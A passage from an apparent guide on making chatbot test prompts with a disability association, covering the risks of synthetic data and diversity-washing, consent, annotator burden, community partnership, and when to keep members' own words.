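A large generated set can make it look as if many people took part. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call this kind of problem *diversity-washing*, which means using synthetic data to respond only superficially to a fair criticism of who is represented in a dataset. Their example is a Microsoft collection of 100,000 synthetic faces made from scans of 511 people. Only 30 of those people were Black men, and several other groups had even fewer scans. Software varied the hair, clothing and expressions, but every Black man's face in the collection came from those 30 men.

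Expanding seeds has the same effect. If three of the association's 60 seeds came from nursing home residents and each seed produced 40 prompts, the final set would contain 120 prompts about nursing homes, all based on what three people wrote. Readers who didn't know this could overestimate the evidence.

Whitney and Norman are also concerned about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies that collected data deceptively delete the models they trained on it, so people have some power when a company misuses their data. Synthetic data weakens this power because it hides where the original data came from, or contains no real people who could object. For example, a generator may have learned about wheelchairs from forum posts whose writers never agreed to help test a chatbot and would have no practical way to withdraw.

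Rossi and colleagues add that real participants can refuse to take part, resist a researcher's assumptions or point out a misunderstanding. An imagined wheelchair user can't tell the developer that the twelve rules miss the point. Generating prompts may also hide why data is scarce. People may be unwilling to contribute, or nobody may have asked them. If former prisoners write few prompts because they fear for their parole, they need a safer way to contribute.

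Birhane goes further in a talk abstract, calling the claim that synthetic data can "augment diversity" empirically unsubstantiated. This seems too sweeping for test prompts, since a generator given the heading "repairs" will write prompts that the set lacked. But somebody had to know that repairs were missing, and the extra prompts give community members no more say over the chatbot. A developer can avoid diversity-washing by publishing how many members wrote prompts, how many prompts a model added, and what members could change or reject.

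### The burden on members

Reading accounts of harm can be as hard on community members as writing them. Felkner and colleagues describe annotators who spent hours reading detailed accounts of violence and hatred against their own communities, and compare this work to content moderation, which can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder. They tried giving the work to GPT-3.5, partly to spare people from it, but the model made too many mistakes.

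Azime and colleagues also generated their prompts partly to reduce people's exposure to disturbing content. The annotators didn't have to write requests for help with violence or abuse, but three of them still read every prompt, and about half of the roughly 2,000 prompts per language were meant to be harmful. The researchers gave the annotators safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support.

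The association can also reduce the reading. At a minute per prompt, three members would need a combined 120 hours to read all 2,400 prompts. They could check a random 100 for realism in a combined five hours, and ten members could each spend an hour looking for what is missing. Members should be able to skip subjects they find painful. They should also be able to choose those subjects, because people from marginalised groups often take part in such projects to be heard, as Zent and colleagues note.

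### Online communities as partners

Zent and colleagues propose that researchers work with online communities as partners in testing and improving models, instead of treating them as a supply of research subjects. They mean groups with a shared identity and norms, so a wheelchair users' forum would qualify but the users of ChatGPT would not. Their proposal has several conditions:

- The community can decline.
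- Researchers begin with its existing rules and guides, so that members don't have to explain the basics.
- Discussions take place in the community's usual spaces, with the organisers' approval.
- The work benefits members as well as researchers.
- Researchers pay participants where appropriate, and offer more to those who use the results to improve the community's shared resources.

If a forum agrees, the association's developer could post the headings from the association's repair guide as a list of situations and ask members what is missing. Their answers could then go into the guide. A public discussion has an advantage over separate reviews because one person's story about a late repair may remind others of their own.

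The proposal is an argument illustrated with hypothetical examples, so nobody knows how well it would work for generated prompts. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that discussions can give organisers and active members more influence while putting off people who seldom post, and that open participation lets in people who want to corrupt the data. Some communities have no habit of discussing shared decisions, and others are so tired of researchers that they have banned surveys. The developer should therefore also accept prompts privately, which would help members who don't want to describe a humiliating experience in front of the forum.

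### When to leave members' words alone

Some prompts should go into the set exactly as members wrote them. This is clearest when the set tests how well the chatbot serves members, because expanded prompts would partly test how it handles details the generator invented. Prompts should also stay unchanged when their wording matters, for example because they mix two languages or use a local name for a benefit. Guan and colleagues similarly built their example dialogues directly from participants' words to keep them close to lived experience.

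Expansion is also risky when only one or two members know a situation. Forty variations on the prompt about the depot's Tuesday loans, with different days, fees and forms, would outnumber the one reliable prompt.

The same goes for accounts of serious harm. If a member describes a carer who took her wheelchair away as a punishment, a model shouldn't invent 40 versions of her account to fill a quota. She may also have agreed to let the association test a chatbot with her words but not to let a model rewrite them. The developer can remove names and places if she approves the result. If the remaining details would still identify her, the developer should leave the prompt out of the set.
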